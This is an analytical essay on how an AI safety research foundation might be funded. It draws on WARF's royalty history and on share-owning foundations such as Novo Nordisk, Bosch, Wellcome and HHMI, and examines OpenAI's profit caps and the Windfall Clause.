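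Today, researchers at the university must tell WARF about their inventions. WARF decides which ones to patent and pays the costs, and the inventor assigns the rights to WARF. Companies license the invention and pay fees, royalties or both. Since July 2026, WARF has given inventors 20 percent of this gross revenue and their laboratory, department and dean's office 5 percent each, under its revenue-sharing rules. After expenses, WARF puts the rest into the investment portfolio that pays for its annual grant.

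Early on, WARF adopted a policy of investing its royalties. Apple found only one occasion when WARF spent the capital, during the Depression, to support 29 professors whom the university might otherwise have laid off.

| Millions of dollars | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross royalties and license fees | 26.6 | 20.8 |
| Share for inventors and other parties | 9.1 | 8.9 |
| Royalties WARF kept | 17.5 | 11.8 |
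| Cost of patenting and licensing | 20.6 | 19.1 |
| Investment income | 195.9 | 266.7 |
| Grants and contributions to the university, excluding property | 86.8 | 95.4 |

In both years WARF spent more on patenting and licensing than it kept in royalties. The royalties were also erratic. WARF kept only $5.2 million in fiscal 2023, according to WARF (2024), so a laboratory funded directly by these royalties would have seen its budget more than triple and then fall by a third. Ten of WARF's 694 active licenses produced about 76 percent of royalties in fiscal 2025. If one of those ten licensees had a bad year, the loss would barely affect the university's grant, because the grant comes from a large and varied investment portfolio. WARF's independence from its licensees thus comes mainly from decades of saving, which began with income from the patents.

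### Who sets the budget and who chooses the research

WARF's board is independent of the university's administration. Keller and Iverson report in *A century of leadership* that all but three of the 74 people who have served as trustees were alumni. The chancellor also has a seat, according to WARF's description of its relationship with the university.

WARF's trustees decide how much to give, and the university's vice chancellor for research identifies the priorities. In the early years, WARF sent its money to a university research committee, which picked the projects. Licensees have had no formal role in either process. In fiscal 2026 WARF provided $160.7 million in support, of which $115.9 million went to the vice chancellor's office and $5.2 million to the Morgridge Institute, a nonprofit medical research organization. The remaining $39.6 million was the value of WARF's free services,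 such as managing patents. WARF had earlier announced $206.9 million for the same year, but that figure included its stake in a research building.

Outside interests can still influence research topics when the funder doesn't choose them. The 2026 total included a special grant of $27 million for fusion energy, national security, quantum technology and brain health. The university's leaders had requested it to build capacity in areas that match federal agencies' priorities. Another $52.9 million for research projects included money for WARF Accelerator and WARF Therapeutics, two programs that help turn discoveries into products. Some of the funding therefore favors work that somebody may eventually license.

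WARF is a supporting organization, not a private foundation. A supporting organization is a kind of public charity that qualifies through its close tie to another charity or public institution. According to UW-Madison, WARF took this form after the IRS threatened its tax exemption in the 1960s. An AI research foundation with a single corporate donor could use the same form only if it attached itself to a university or another qualifying body, and the donor could not legally control it.

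### The margarine dispute

WARF had no shareholders, but it still used its patents to protect Wisconsin's dairy industry. Steenbock assigned them on the condition that WARF would not license margarine makers without the consent of the university's president. The president depended on money from a state legislature that had petitioned Congress in 1925 to ban margarine nationwide. Standard Brands, which sold irradiated yeast, had to agree not to sell it for use in margarine. Apple found that even some professors who opposed patenting university research supported the policy. They wanted to protect the state's main agricultural industry and thought people could get vitamin D from other foods.

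The policy came under attack after WARF sued Vitamin Technologists for patent infringement. A district court ruled for WARF, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision in November 1944. In the opinion, *Vitamin Technologists v. Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation*, Denman (1945) called margarine "the butter of the poor". WARF's own business manager had testified that rickets was especially common among poorer people, so WARF was keeping a remedy out of a food eaten by many of the people most likely to get the disease.

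WARF asked for a rehearing and defended its refusal to license margarine makers. A trustee said in an affidavit that people at the university had feared margarine makers would falsely advertise their product as equal to butter. WARF also pointed out that a committee of the American Medical Association had decided in 1937 that milk was the only food fortified with vitamin D it would consider approving. The judges were not persuaded, because WARF already supervised its other licensees' advertising and had licensed flour, oats and yeast, which the committee did not accept either. In January 1945 all three judges concluded that the refusal was against the public interest and was reason enough to deny WARF an injunction.

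The judges condemned the foundation's licensing policy on margarine but invalidated the patents on other grounds, so a foundation with a blameless policy could have lost them too. Some accounts, including the university's, wrongly give margarine as the reason. Denman objected that the claims covered the effects of ordinary sunlight and that Steenbock had waited too long to claim the treatment of yeast. Judge Healy, who agreed with the result, thought the sunlight objection doubtful and relied on earlier experiments that had already used the process.

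Meanwhile, the Justice Department had also charged that WARF conspired with 16 companies to suppress competition in vitamin D, according to Time's *Storm Over Sunshine D*. WARF's historian, Kevin Walters, argues in WARF's *Agreeing to Disagree* that the department misunderstood the patents, which could not create a monopoly over a vitamin available from sunlight and oily fish. By the 1940s, shoppers could also buy synthetic vitamin D made without Steenbock's process. In a 1946 settlement, WARF admitted no wrongdoing and gave up its remaining patent rights to the public.

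Walters acknowledges in WARF's *Get the Sunshine In* that the margarine policy "raises legitimate ethical questions", but he defends the rest of the licensing program. WARF tested the products that carried its name and turned down makers of chewing gum, tobacco, beer and bed sheets who wanted vitamin D mainly for their advertising. These are real benefits of having a nonprofit control an invention. But WARF used the same power to refuse margarine, a cheap food, and a small group in Wisconsin made both kinds of decision.

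WARF continued to make grants after the settlement. By the end of 1939, licenses had brought in about $7.5 million, and the trustees had been investing WARF's share. Steenbock's main patent had expired in August 1945, so WARF would soon have lost most of the license income even without the settlement.

### How royalties affected the science

F. B. Morrison, a professor of animal husbandry, worried in 1925 that patents would draw researchers toward commercially promising projects. Steenbock's career gives this concern some support. In January 1923 he told a cracker manufacturers' association that production questions belonged to its chemists, not to a scientist. After he patented the irradiation process, he spent much of his time helping companies use it on their products. In 1939 he wrote that he saw no reason not to give some scientific questions preference "because of their utilitarian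 aspect".

WARF also became a competitor. In the 1930s, many dairies could add a concentrate called Vitex to their milk for less than Steenbock's method cost them. WARF paid to develop its own concentrate and introduced it in 1937 as "a defensive measure". The concentrate also benefited the public, since irradiated milk cost more than plain milk and the trustees wanted vitamin D to reach ordinary families. Apple concludes that Steenbock would have called his applied work humanitarian, but that without the patents he would have had less reason to do it.

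The closest parallel to safety research at an AI company concerned toxicity. Some pediatricians suspected that too much vitamin D might be harmful. Steenbock and Henry Scott, WARF's first full-time employee, ran experiments to strengthen the evidence on irradiated foods and the credibility of licensed products. They worked out the best dose for people and which foods were suitable, both of which doctors needed to know. But they worked for or closely with WARF, whose income depended on the results. Nothing in Apple's or Walters' account suggests that they distorted a result. Still, the legal separation gave the royalties to a nonprofit but left the safety testing with people who had a stake in sales.

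WARF later used some of the same license terms as a commercial patent owner. Under the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *Final Judgment* (1970), it could no longer require licensees to hand over their patents on improvements to its technology. WARF consented to the judgment without admitting fault. In a later dispute over a vitamin D patent, Judge Joseph Bataillon found that WARF had "improperly favored its own affiliated university" over Washington University and concealed information to keep nearly all the royalties, according to Isthmus' *Court ruling recalls earlier scientific misconduct allegations involving Hector DeLuca and WARF*.

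### The stem cell patents

The vitamin D dispute was mostly about food companies and their customers, but WARF's stem cell licenses affected other scientists. WARF held the basic patents on James Thomson's method of isolating human embryonic stem cells, according to WisBusiness' *Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation changes stem cell policies*. According to GEN, anyone in the United States who worked with the cells for "commercial purposes" had to pay WARF, which counted a nonprofit's research as commercial if a company sponsored it. A university laboratory could therefore need a royalty-bearing license for a basic experiment because a company was paying for it.

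Some organizations did their stem cell research abroad, and some observers thought this was to avoid the patents. The patents' effect is hard to separate from that of politics. BioWorld blamed WARF's fees for part of the shortage of industry-sponsored research in the United States but put more weight on President George W. Bush's limits on federal funding. In WARF's favor, it charged nonprofits a reduced royalty rate and offered licensees training, and a nonprofit affiliate distributed cells to researchers.

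In January 2007 WARF stopped requiring universities and other nonprofits to take a license for industry-funded research, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Tech-Transfer Arm of U. of Wisconsin Retreats From Licensing Demands*. Jeanne Loring, a stem cell scientist who had criticized the patents, welcomed the change. But in McCook's *Stem cell patents loosened*, she said researchers would remain largely beholden to WARF while the patents lasted. The US patent office initially rejected the patents on review but eventually upheld them. By then WARF had signed 30 license agreements with 25 companies. In WisBusiness' *U.S. Patent Office Issues Certificates to Uphold WARF Stem Cell Patents*, WARF's Gulbrandsen said license revenue supports further research at the university.

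That defense is accurate, but it covers only one university's research. WARF's strict terms raised money for scientists in Madison but increased costs for scientists elsewhere. A foundation that funds AI safety research would face the same temptation if it earned its income by charging for something other safety researchers needed.

### What an AI company could hand over

Steenbock published his method, and companies paid to license it because using it without a license was illegal. AI companies mostly earn money by selling access to models that run on computers they control. Rivals can't copy those models because the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are secret and training a comparable model takes enormous computing power. Patents protect this income much less. If an AI company gave all its patents to a foundation but kept its weights and chips, the foundation might receive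 very little.

Another difference is that Steenbock gave up his rights before the patent office had granted any of the patents, and he had no investors. A large AI company would need its investors to accept a permanent claim on a business they had already paid to build. A founder could write such a claim into a new company's documents much more easily, but nobody would know yet whether it would be worth anything.

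A foundation could instead own the right to a percentage of the company's revenue. Suppose the company sells $20 billion of AI services a year and owes the foundation 1 percent, or $200 million. If the foundation spends the money as it arrives and sales halve, its research budget falls to $100 million. If it follows WARF's policy, it invests the royalties and spends 5 percent of the fund each year. Assuming investment returns just cover that spending, the fund reaches $2 billion after ten years and pays for $100 million of research annually. If sales then halved, the fund would grow more slowly, but the research budget would not fall.

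This protection delays spending on research. With $200 million in the fund after the first year, the foundation could spend only $10 million on research. Donors who expect the most dangerous AI systems within a few years would probably reject that schedule. They could compromise by spending half of each payment and investing the rest, but the half they spent would still rise and fall with the company's sales.

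A revenue royalty would also need a carefully written contract, because the company could shrink its payments by selling through a subsidiary or by bundling a model with other software and assigning most of the price to the other software. The contract would need to define revenue broadly, give the foundation the right to inspect the accounts, and bind anyone who buys the company. Basing payments on sales would be safer than basing them on profits, because an AI company can grow for years while losing money. The payments would be tax-free as royalties only if they were for something the foundation owned, such as software rights.

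Owning the weights would bring a foundation closer to WARF's position. The company would transfer its models to the foundation and pay for a license to run them. The foundation would need a right to every later model, since a single model can lose most of its commercial value within a year or two. The arrangement would also require security good enough to stop theft, because stolen weights could lose much of their value almost immediately. WARF never had that problem because patents are public documents.

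The foundation would also need to be a public charity, because the self-dealing rules would probably stop a private foundation from licensing the weights back to the company that donated them. It might have only one licensee, which would make it less independent than it looked. WARF can afford to lose one of its hundreds of licenses, but a foundation with a single licensee would cut off its own income if it withheld the license after an alarming safety finding. It would need large savings before it could credibly refuse.

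A more modest option is a license that lets the foundation's researchers study the weights without owning or selling them. The license would bring in no money, so the researchers' pay would have to come from elsewhere, but it could give them access that royalties cannot buy. To be useful, it would have to cover unreleased models, guarantee enough computing power for experiments, protect the right to publish, and continue even if the company disliked the results. The stem cell dispute shows why the license would also have to define its terms carefully. If the company allowed only "noncommercial" research, it might later exclude a university scientist with a grant from a rival.

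Shares would be the simplest thing to transfer. A company wouldn't have to define its revenue or hand over secrets, and the foundation would gain from every future model without negotiating for each one. The company's founders or other shareholders would have to give up part of their stake, and the foundation would need permission to sell shares that were not yet publicly traded. Until it sold them, its research budget would depend on what investors thought the company was worth.

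## Foundations that live on a company's shares: Novo Nordisk, Wellcome and Howard Hughes

Three of the world's largest private funders of medical research each began with the stock of a single company. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark still controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The Wellcome Trust in Britain sold its drug company in stages between 1986 and 1995. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) in the United States owned an aircraft maker until 1985, when it sold the whole business to General Motors.

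Such a sale makes the endowment less dependent on the company. Suppose two foundations each have assets of 100 and spend 5 percent a year. One holds only the company's shares. The other has 5 percent of its assets in those shares and the rest in investments that keep their value. If the share price halves, the first must cut its annual budget from 5 to 2.5, while the second can still spend about 4.9.

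If the shares double instead, the concentrated foundation can spend 10 and the diversified one only 5.25, so a founder who expects the company to grow has a legitimate reason to keep the stock. Some foundations reduce these swings by spending a percentage of their average assets over several years. With a three-year average, the concentrated foundation would spend about 4.2 in the year of the fall, 3.3 in the next and 2.5 in the one after that. Its researchers would have time to finish their projects before the full cut took effect.

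### Novo Nordisk: most of the votes, a quarter of the capital

The Novo Nordisk Foundation traces its history to 1922, when the Danish scientist August Krogh obtained the rights to make insulin in Scandinavia. It owns all of Novo Holdings, an investment company that manages its wealth. Novo Holdings controls Novo Nordisk, which makes the obesity drug Wegovy, and Novonesis, which makes enzymes and microorganisms for industry.

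At the end of 2024, Novo Holdings held about 28.1 percent of Novo Nordisk's share capital and 77.1 percent of the votes, according to the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Its share of the votes is larger because it owns all the A shares, which each carry ten times as many votes as a B share, according to Novo Nordisk's *Ownership and share model*. For example, if a company had 24 A shares with ten votes each and 76 B shares with one vote each, an owner of all the A shares and four B shares would have 28 percent of the capital and 77 percent of the votes (244 of 316).

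Outside investors therefore receive most of Novo Nordisk's dividends, while the Foundation chooses the company's board. The Foundation's articles forbid it to sell the A shares. US limits on business holdings would generally stop an American private foundation from holding so many votes. Even so, Novo Nordisk is often compared with OpenAI, which a nonprofit also controls.

Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* describes separate management for the commercial and grant-making sides, but both answer to the Foundation's board. That board elects the board of Novo Holdings, sets the overall financial strategy and decides the grants. Novo Holdings collects dividends from the two Novo companies, sells some stock when they buy back shares, and earns returns on a large portfolio of other investments. Over the past ten years, about half of its results have come from the Novo companies' dividends.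 It pays a dividend to the Foundation, whose board must keep enough in reserve to buy new shares if the companies need capital.

Novo Holdings' total assets fell by 34 percent in 2025, as investors lost confidence in Novo Nordisk. Novo Holdings attributed the fall to the drop in the drug maker's market value, according to BioSpace's *Novo Holdings assets fell 34% in 2025 as its namesake drugmaker struggled*. The table combines figures from the Foundation's report with 2024 asset values from Novo Holdings' *Performance Report 2024*.

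| Billions of Danish kroner | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of shares in Novo Nordisk and Novonesis | 831 | 456 |
| Value of other investments | 229 | 238 |
| Dividends from the two companies to Novo Holdings | 13.0 | 15.4 |
| Dividend from Novo Holdings to the Foundation | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| The Foundation's grants, after adjustments | 8.1 | 10.8 |

Shares in the two companies lost 45 percent of their value, yet the Foundation awarded more money than ever. One reason is that profits held up better than share prices. Novo Nordisk's net profit rose slightly in 2025, to DKK 102 billion, and the two companies together paid Novo Holdings more than the year before. The Foundation also awarded more than it earned, DKK 10.8 billion against DKK 8.0 billion, and covered the difference from its own equity.

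The Novo Nordisk Foundation's main protection against a fall in its wealth is that it gives away very little of it each year. Its 2025 grants came to about 1.6 percent of the DKK 694 billion that Novo Holdings managed at the end of the year. If the foundation had been spending 5 percent of those assets each year, the fall in their value would have forced it to cut its budget from DKK 53 billion to about DKK 35 billion.

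A longer slump would make it harder for the Foundation to keep up its funding. Novo Nordisk expects its sales and operating profit to fall by 4 to 12 percent in 2026, while the Foundation plans to raise its awards to about DKK 11.9 billion. The Foundation has also promised researchers DKK 26.8 billion that it has not yet paid. It made many of those promises in better years, and it will have to pay them whatever happens to the share price.

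### The Foundation's intervention in 2025

In May 2025, after talks between the leaders of the company's board and the Novo Nordisk Foundation's board, Novo Nordisk announced that it would replace its chief executive. The Foundation supported the decision, and its chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, joined the company's board as an observer. The Foundation says it wanted to be closer to the board's discussions while the company faced market challenges.

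In October several of the company's directors announced they would leave because they disagreed about who should sit on the board in future. Shareholders elected a new board in November, with Sørensen as chair. He stepped down as chair of Novo Holdings but remained chair of the Foundation. The Foundation acknowledges that chairing both the company and the Foundation breaks the Novo Group's own governance principles. It says he will chair the company for no more than two to three years, to help it regain its growth and to find a successor.

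The Foundation's votes let it change the leadership of one of Europe's largest companies within months, although it owned little more than a quarter of the capital. But it used this power to restore growth, and in doing so suspended a rule that kept it separate from the company. If the foundation behind an AI company did the same, the person with the most authority over grants for studying the company's models would also be responsible for selling those models.

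The Foundation's research topics also overlap with the company's business. The Foundation's articles list metabolic research and diabetes hospitals among its purposes. In 2025 it awarded DKK 473 million to a project on a type of heart failure linked to diabetes and obesity, and in 2026 it announced a European program to speed up the discovery of drugs for such diseases, according to RTTNews' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Funds Pan-European Next Generation Therapeutics For Cardiometabolic Diseases*. Novo Holdings' *Responsible Investment Report 2025* describes "considerable alignment" between the grants and the holding company's investments.

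Overlap of this kind is weak evidence of commercial influence, because diabetes and heart disease harm so many people that an independent funder might well choose them too. The Foundation also pays for quantum computing, school meals in East Africa and new forests in Denmark. It awarded DKK 3.1 billion in open competitions, some of which invite researchers to propose their own ideas. A better test would be how readily it funds studies of the side effects of Novo Nordisk's drugs, or of cheap alternatives to them.

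### Bosch: dividends for the charity, votes for someone else

The German engineering company Bosch separates ownership of its capital from voting control. A charity, the Robert Bosch Stiftung, owns 94 percent of the company's capital, according to Bosch. The charity receives dividends but has transferred its voting rights to a separate body, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, as Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution* explains. The founder's family retains about 7 percent of the votes with only 0.001 percent of the capital, according to Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Bosch Family Restructures Stake in Robert Bosch GmbH* (2020).

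The charity's directors have no say in the company's strategy, so they could not do what the Novo Nordisk Foundation did in 2025. They also don't have to defend the company's business decisions. But they still need its dividends, so their grants would suffer if Bosch had a bad decade. The body that holds the votes must protect the company's long-term existence and financial independence, but it is not required to protect a research budget.

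If an AI company copied Bosch's structure, the research foundation's staff could publish an alarming result without having to decide how the company should respond.

### How companies owned by foundations perform

Economists might expect foundation-owned companies to do badly, because a foundation has no shareholders who profit from pressing managers for better results, and its directors can't keep the gains. Most of the research on this comes from Denmark, where foundations own many large businesses.

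*Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) compared the largest Danish companies in the 1980s and early 1990s by type of owner, and found that those owned by foundations performed about as well as the others. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and colleagues, 2018), also using Danish data, found that foundation-owned companies survived longer, replaced their managers less often and borrowed less. Low debt makes a company less likely to fail in a bad year, which suits a foundation that relies on the company for the money it gives away.

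Hansmann and Thomsen's *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013) studied more than 100 foundation-owned Danish companies and found better results where the foundation's board kept more distance from the company's management. That finding counts against having one person chair both boards, as at Novo Nordisk, for a long period, though a short period in a crisis may be different.

None of these studies could assign companies to foundations at random. Founders may be more likely to give away a company that is already stable and profitable, which would make foundation ownership look better than it is. Charters that forbid a sale also protect a company from takeover, so it may stay independent longer without being better run. A healthy Danish manufacturer is also a poor guide to an AI company that needs huge amounts of outside capital, because an owner that avoids debt and insists on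 keeping a majority of votes could struggle to pay for new data centers.

The studies also measure company performance, while a research funder cares about its grants. Wellcome's drug company did not survive as an independent business, but the Trust that sold it became much richer.

### Wellcome: from one company to a portfolio

Henry Wellcome, an American-born pharmaceutical entrepreneur, left his company to a charitable trust when he died in 1936. The Trust was the company's sole owner for the next 50 years and paid for its grants with the dividends, according to Wellcome's *Investments*.

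In the 1980s Wellcome's trustees became increasingly worried that all their investments were in one company, The Independent reported, and in February 1986 they floated it on the stock market, selling 21 percent. This also helped the company, which could now use its shares to pay for acquisitions, German (1995) notes in *Charity and company move along diverging routes*.

The Wellcome Trust needed court approval to reduce its stake further, and in May 1992 the High Court allowed it to go from 73.6 percent to 25 percent, according to The Pharma Letter's *Wellcome Sell-Off Sanctioned* (1992). The Trust then sold £2 billion of shares, which left it with just over 40 percent. It expected to have about £220 million to spend the following year, twice as much as before, according to The Independent's *Trust hopes to end 'brain drain'*.

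Spending could rise so quickly because the drug company paid low dividends. German reported that by January 1995 the Trust's income was approaching £300 million a year, and barely a fifth of it came from the company. Wellcome's shares yielded 3.2 percent, while the London market as a whole yielded more than 4 percent, a difference of at least £8 million a year on £1 billion of stock. Part of the increase was extra cash rather than extra wealth, because a company that pays out less has more to invest in its own growth. But a foundation that relies on dividends can't spend that growth on research.

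Glaxo, a larger drug company, bid for Wellcome in 1995. *The Sale of Wellcome plc (A)* (Bagley and Khanna, 1995) describes how Wellcome's board opposed the bid, which left the decision to the Trust as the largest shareholder. The Trust sold, and had £6.8 billion afterwards and about 20 percent more to spend the next year (Wilkie, *A Wellcome injection of funds*). Its director, Bridget Ogilvie, said a "more stable asset base" would help the Trust plan for the long term. More than a third of its grants already ran for five years or longer, which she thought gave scientists the chance to do risky work.

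It is harder to tell whether the company had shaped the Trust's agenda. The company made AZT, the first approved drug for HIV. German wrote in 1995 that the Trust was putting more emphasis on AIDS research, but Wilkie reported that it did not fund the subject because others were funding it well. The Trust did pay for a national survey of sexual behavior, which researchers needed to predict the spread of AIDS. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher had vetoed the survey, so the Trust's funding shows that a private endowment can protect research from a government as well as from a company.

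Wellcome's portfolio is now worth £39.9 billion, spread over listed shares, private companies, property and other assets. In the year to September 2022 it returned 1.7 percent, a loss of 5.9 percent after inflation, but charitable spending still rose by 11 percent to £1.4 billion, according to Wellcome. Wellcome Trust's *Annual Financial Report* shows that spending had reached £1.9 billion three years later. That is nearly 5 percent of the portfolio, about three times the proportion that the Novo Nordisk Foundation awarded in 2025. The Danish foundation's duty to keep reserves for its companies explains some of the gap, but Wellcome can also afford to spend a larger share of its wealth because a fall in one company's shares cannot wipe out a third of it in a year.

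### Howard Hughes: a charity that did little research

Howard Hughes, the aviator and film producer, created the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) to solve a business problem. In September 1953 the secretary of the Air Force gave him 90 days to sort out Hughes Tool Company, a defense contractor whose senior staff were threatening to resign. On the last day, Hughes chartered an aircraft company and a medical institute. He gave all the aircraft company's stock to the institute and made himself the institute's only trustee, according to Brinkley's 1986 magazine investigation, *The Richest*.

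The medical research charity now owned an entire defense company on paper, but Hughes had left it with $18 million of debt and no endowment. For ten years, lease and debt payments returned most of its income to Hughes Tool, which he owned. The institute spent less than $45,000 on research in its first full year and less than $5 million in its first decade. By Hughes's death in 1976, it had provided about $63 million over 23 years, an average of less than $3 million a year, according to *Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, an encyclopedia history.

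In 1955 the IRS ruled that HHMI was "merely a device for siphoning off otherwise taxable income". It reversed the ruling in 1957 and accepted HHMI as a tax-exempt charity, less than three months after Hughes made an interest-free loan of $205,000 to Vice President Richard Nixon's brother. Brinkley found no apparent reason for the reversal but did not prove that the loan caused it.

The dispute later turned to how much HHMI had to spend. HHMI was a medical research organization rather than a private foundation, and this type of charity had to spend 3.5 percent of its endowment each year. Hughes Aircraft had no market price, so the institute and the IRS could disagree about how much that was. The IRS maintained that HHMI did too little research to justify its tax status. HHMI spent $56 million in 1983, far more than in any year of its founder's life, but that was only about 1 percent of the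 price Hughes Aircraft sold for two years later. Any foundation with stock in a private AI company could have the same dispute with the tax authorities.

Hughes left no valid will and had named no other trustee, so control of the institute was open, and whoever won it would also control the aircraft company. In 1984 a Delaware judge let the state's attorney general choose four new trustees and the institute another four, who together would pick a ninth. The attorney general's office had decisive influence because the board was empty. No regulator had replaced Hughes during the two decades when he was the sole trustee and the institute did very little research.

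Spending had started to rise before the ruling, from $18 million in 1981 to $56 million in 1983. The institute's officers hoped the increase would help their case with the judge, according to Brinkley.

The new trustees decided in January 1985 that they had a legal duty to diversify (Los Angeles Times, *GM to Purchase Hughes Aircraft*, 1985). William Lummis, a trustee and a nephew of Hughes, had originally favored selling 75 percent and keeping the rest. The trustees' bankers advised that a single buyer would probably pay more than the stock market, because buyers pay extra for control (Los Angeles Times, *'For Sale' Sign Makes Hughes Aircraft Jittery*, 1985).

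General Motors paid about $5.2 billion for Hughes Aircraft, nearly 20 times the company's profit for the previous year. Only $2.7 billion of this was cash or its equivalent. The rest was a new class of GM stock whose value depended partly on how well Hughes Aircraft did, so HHMI was still exposed to the company after selling it. HHMI had negotiated a guarantee that GM would pay the difference if the shares were below $60 at the end of 1989. In *Choppin On Hughes And Its New Ventures*, an interview with Powledge, HHMI's president, Purnell Choppin, said this guarantee helped to protect the institute in the stock market crash of October 1987.

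The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that HHMI still owned 76 percent of the special shares in late 1988, a stake worth nearly $3 billion, and that a dispute over a canceled Navy contract had strained its relations with GM. A few months later GM agreed to buy back almost $1 billion of the stock. A foundation can take years to diversify a large holding even after it has found a willing buyer.

The sale also settled the argument about the institute's worth. In 1987 HHMI paid the government $35 million and promised to spend $500 million over ten years on top of the 3.5 percent. Greene's *HHMI to Boost, Broaden Spending on Research* reports that the agreement let the institute fund science education and fellowships for independent researchers for the first time. In fiscal 2025 the institute spent $847 million on medical research and had net assets of $27.6 billion, according to its accounts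 (HHMI, 2025).

HHMI gave its scientists freedom as well as money. It employs researchers at universities and reviews their work every few years, but doesn't tell them what to study. Eric Kandel, who was studying memory in sea snails, told Brinkley that with ordinary government grants he would have worried about losing support if he had no results within a year or two. An AI safety researcher whose project would take ten years would want the same terms. HHMI could offer these terms on this scale only after it sold the company.

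### What a foundation gives up when it sells

HHMI lost very little by giving up control of Hughes Aircraft. It had given the company's managers almost no direction, and the buyer paid a premium for control that the institute had hardly used. Wellcome gave up more, because after 1995 it had no say in what happened to the business its founder had built. But the Trust existed to support research, and someone who cared mainly about research would have made the same choice.

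The best reason for a safety foundation to keep its shares is control, which could matter much more in AI because the danger being studied may be the company's own conduct. A foundation with a majority of the votes could elect directors who would delay a risky model or give outside scientists access to it before release. A foundation with a diversified portfolio and no votes can only pay people to study whatever the company lets them see.

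But the foundation would lose money by being cautious. If a delay cut the share price by 10 percent, the concentrated foundation's budget would fall from 5 to 4.5, while the diversified one's would fall by only 0.025. The directors might order the delay anyway, but the Novo Nordisk Foundation's one dramatic use of its votes in 2025 was meant to help the company grow faster.

Shares with extra votes solve part of this problem. If a foundation's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the foundation needs only about 9.1 percent of the capital for a majority of the votes, and it could sell the rest of its stake. If the company is small, the remaining stake might be a modest part of a large endowment.

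A 9.1 percent stake in a leading AI company valued at $500 billion would be worth about $45 billion, well over the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's entire net assets. A foundation would need more than $860 billion in other investments for that stake to make up only 5 percent of its wealth. No foundation could control such a company and also have a budget that the company's share price barely affects.

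A founder who wants both would need two bodies. One would hold the votes and have no research program to protect. The other would receive ordinary shares, sell them as fast as the market allowed, and pay scientists from the proceeds. Bosch already separates the votes from the dividends, but its charity has kept the shares.

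## OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints OpenAI's directors and has owned about a quarter of the company's shares since October 2025. At Bosch, by contrast, one body holds the votes and another receives the dividends. The foundation has promised to spend $25 billion on medical research and on "AI resilience", a program that includes research into the safety of AI models. At the end of 2025 its holdings were worth about $167 billion, more than those of any other US charity, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report.

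### From donations to capped profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Backers including Amazon Web Services and the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel pledged $1 billion in donations, as Weiss recounts in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026). Its budget depended on donors rather than customers, and nobody owned shares that could lose value because of a worrying research result. No later version of OpenAI separated research from revenue so completely. In March 2019, OpenAI announced it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing power and staff, and it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise the money.

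The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and most of its directors held no equity in it. Investors and employees could earn profits up to a cap, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. For the first investors, the cap was 100 times their investment. If one of them invested $10 million and the stake earned $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $500 million. Later investors reportedly accepted lower caps. Microsoft's rumored cap was 20 times its $1 billion investment of 2019, or $20 billion.

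OpenAI said it adopted the caps because it wanted most of the value it created to benefit everyone, and wanted investors and employees to balance commerce against safety. But the caps were poorly timed to pay for safety research. The nonprofit's stake in the subsidiary was only about 2 percent, according to 2023 reporting that critics cited in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). Larger sums would have arrived only after OpenAI had made its investors enormously rich, and perhaps only after it had built the systems that researchers most needed to study in advance.

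The Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford, has a similar aim and the same weakness. An AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they became very large compared with the world economy. For example, a clause might take 20 percent of any yearly profit above 1 percent of world output. If world output were $120 trillion, the threshold would be $1.2 trillion. A company with a profit of $1 trillion would owe nothing, and a company with a profit of $1.5 trillion would owe 20 percent of the $300 billion above the threshold, or $60 billion.

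OpenAI's caps limited how much each investor could receive over the life of an investment, so the nonprofit's income depended on when people had invested and on what terms. A windfall clause would apply to the company's total profit, whoever the investors were, and several rivals could adopt the same clause without changing their ownership structures. But both arrangements are promises about money that doesn't exist yet, and investors have a strong incentive to renegotiate as it gets closer. OpenAI's nonprofit gave up its claim to profits above the caps six years after the company introduced them.

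### Why caps and outside directors may fail

Gad Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, doubts that profit caps make investors care more about safety. One reason is that many investors in AI startups don't rely on returns from their shares. Technology companies invest to get early access to a startup's technology and staff, or to create demand for their own products. Deals that included corporate investors supplied 89.7 percent of the money invested in generative AI startups in 2023. In a survey of 79 corporate investment units, only 11 percent put financial returns ahead of strategic aims like these. A cap on returns from shares doesn't limit what a cloud provider earns by selling computing power to a startup it has invested in.

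Caps can also turn investors against safety measures that would pay for themselves. Weiss imagines a startup worth $100 million with two equal owners, one of whom has a cap. Its managers propose a safety feature that is equally likely to raise the startup's value to $120 million by preventing lawsuits or to lower it to $90 million because of its cost. The uncapped owner gains $2.5 million on average and supports the feature. The capped owner's position depends on the size of the cap.

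| Cap on the owner's payout | Payout without the feature | Average payout with the feature | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | None |
| $50 million | $50 million | $47.5 million | Loses $2.5 million |
| $500 million | $50 million | $52.5 million | Gains $2.5 million |

With a cap of $50 million, the owner shares in any loss but not in any gain, so it has a financial reason to vote against the feature. The highest cap is so far above the likely payout that it has no effect.

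The same arithmetic can favor safety when the gamble is reckless. Suppose the managers instead want to release a model early, with an even chance of raising the startup's value to $160 million or cutting it to $60 million. An uncapped owner would gain $5 million on average. An owner with a $50 million cap would receive either $50 million or $30 million, an average loss of $10 million, and so would rather wait. A cap close to the expected payout makes investors cautious about money, which helps when the financially cautious choice is also the safe one.

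OpenAI's investors evidently thought the profit cap mattered. According to a Reuters report that Weiss cites, OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in 2024 depended on whether the company could change its structure and remove the cap within two years.

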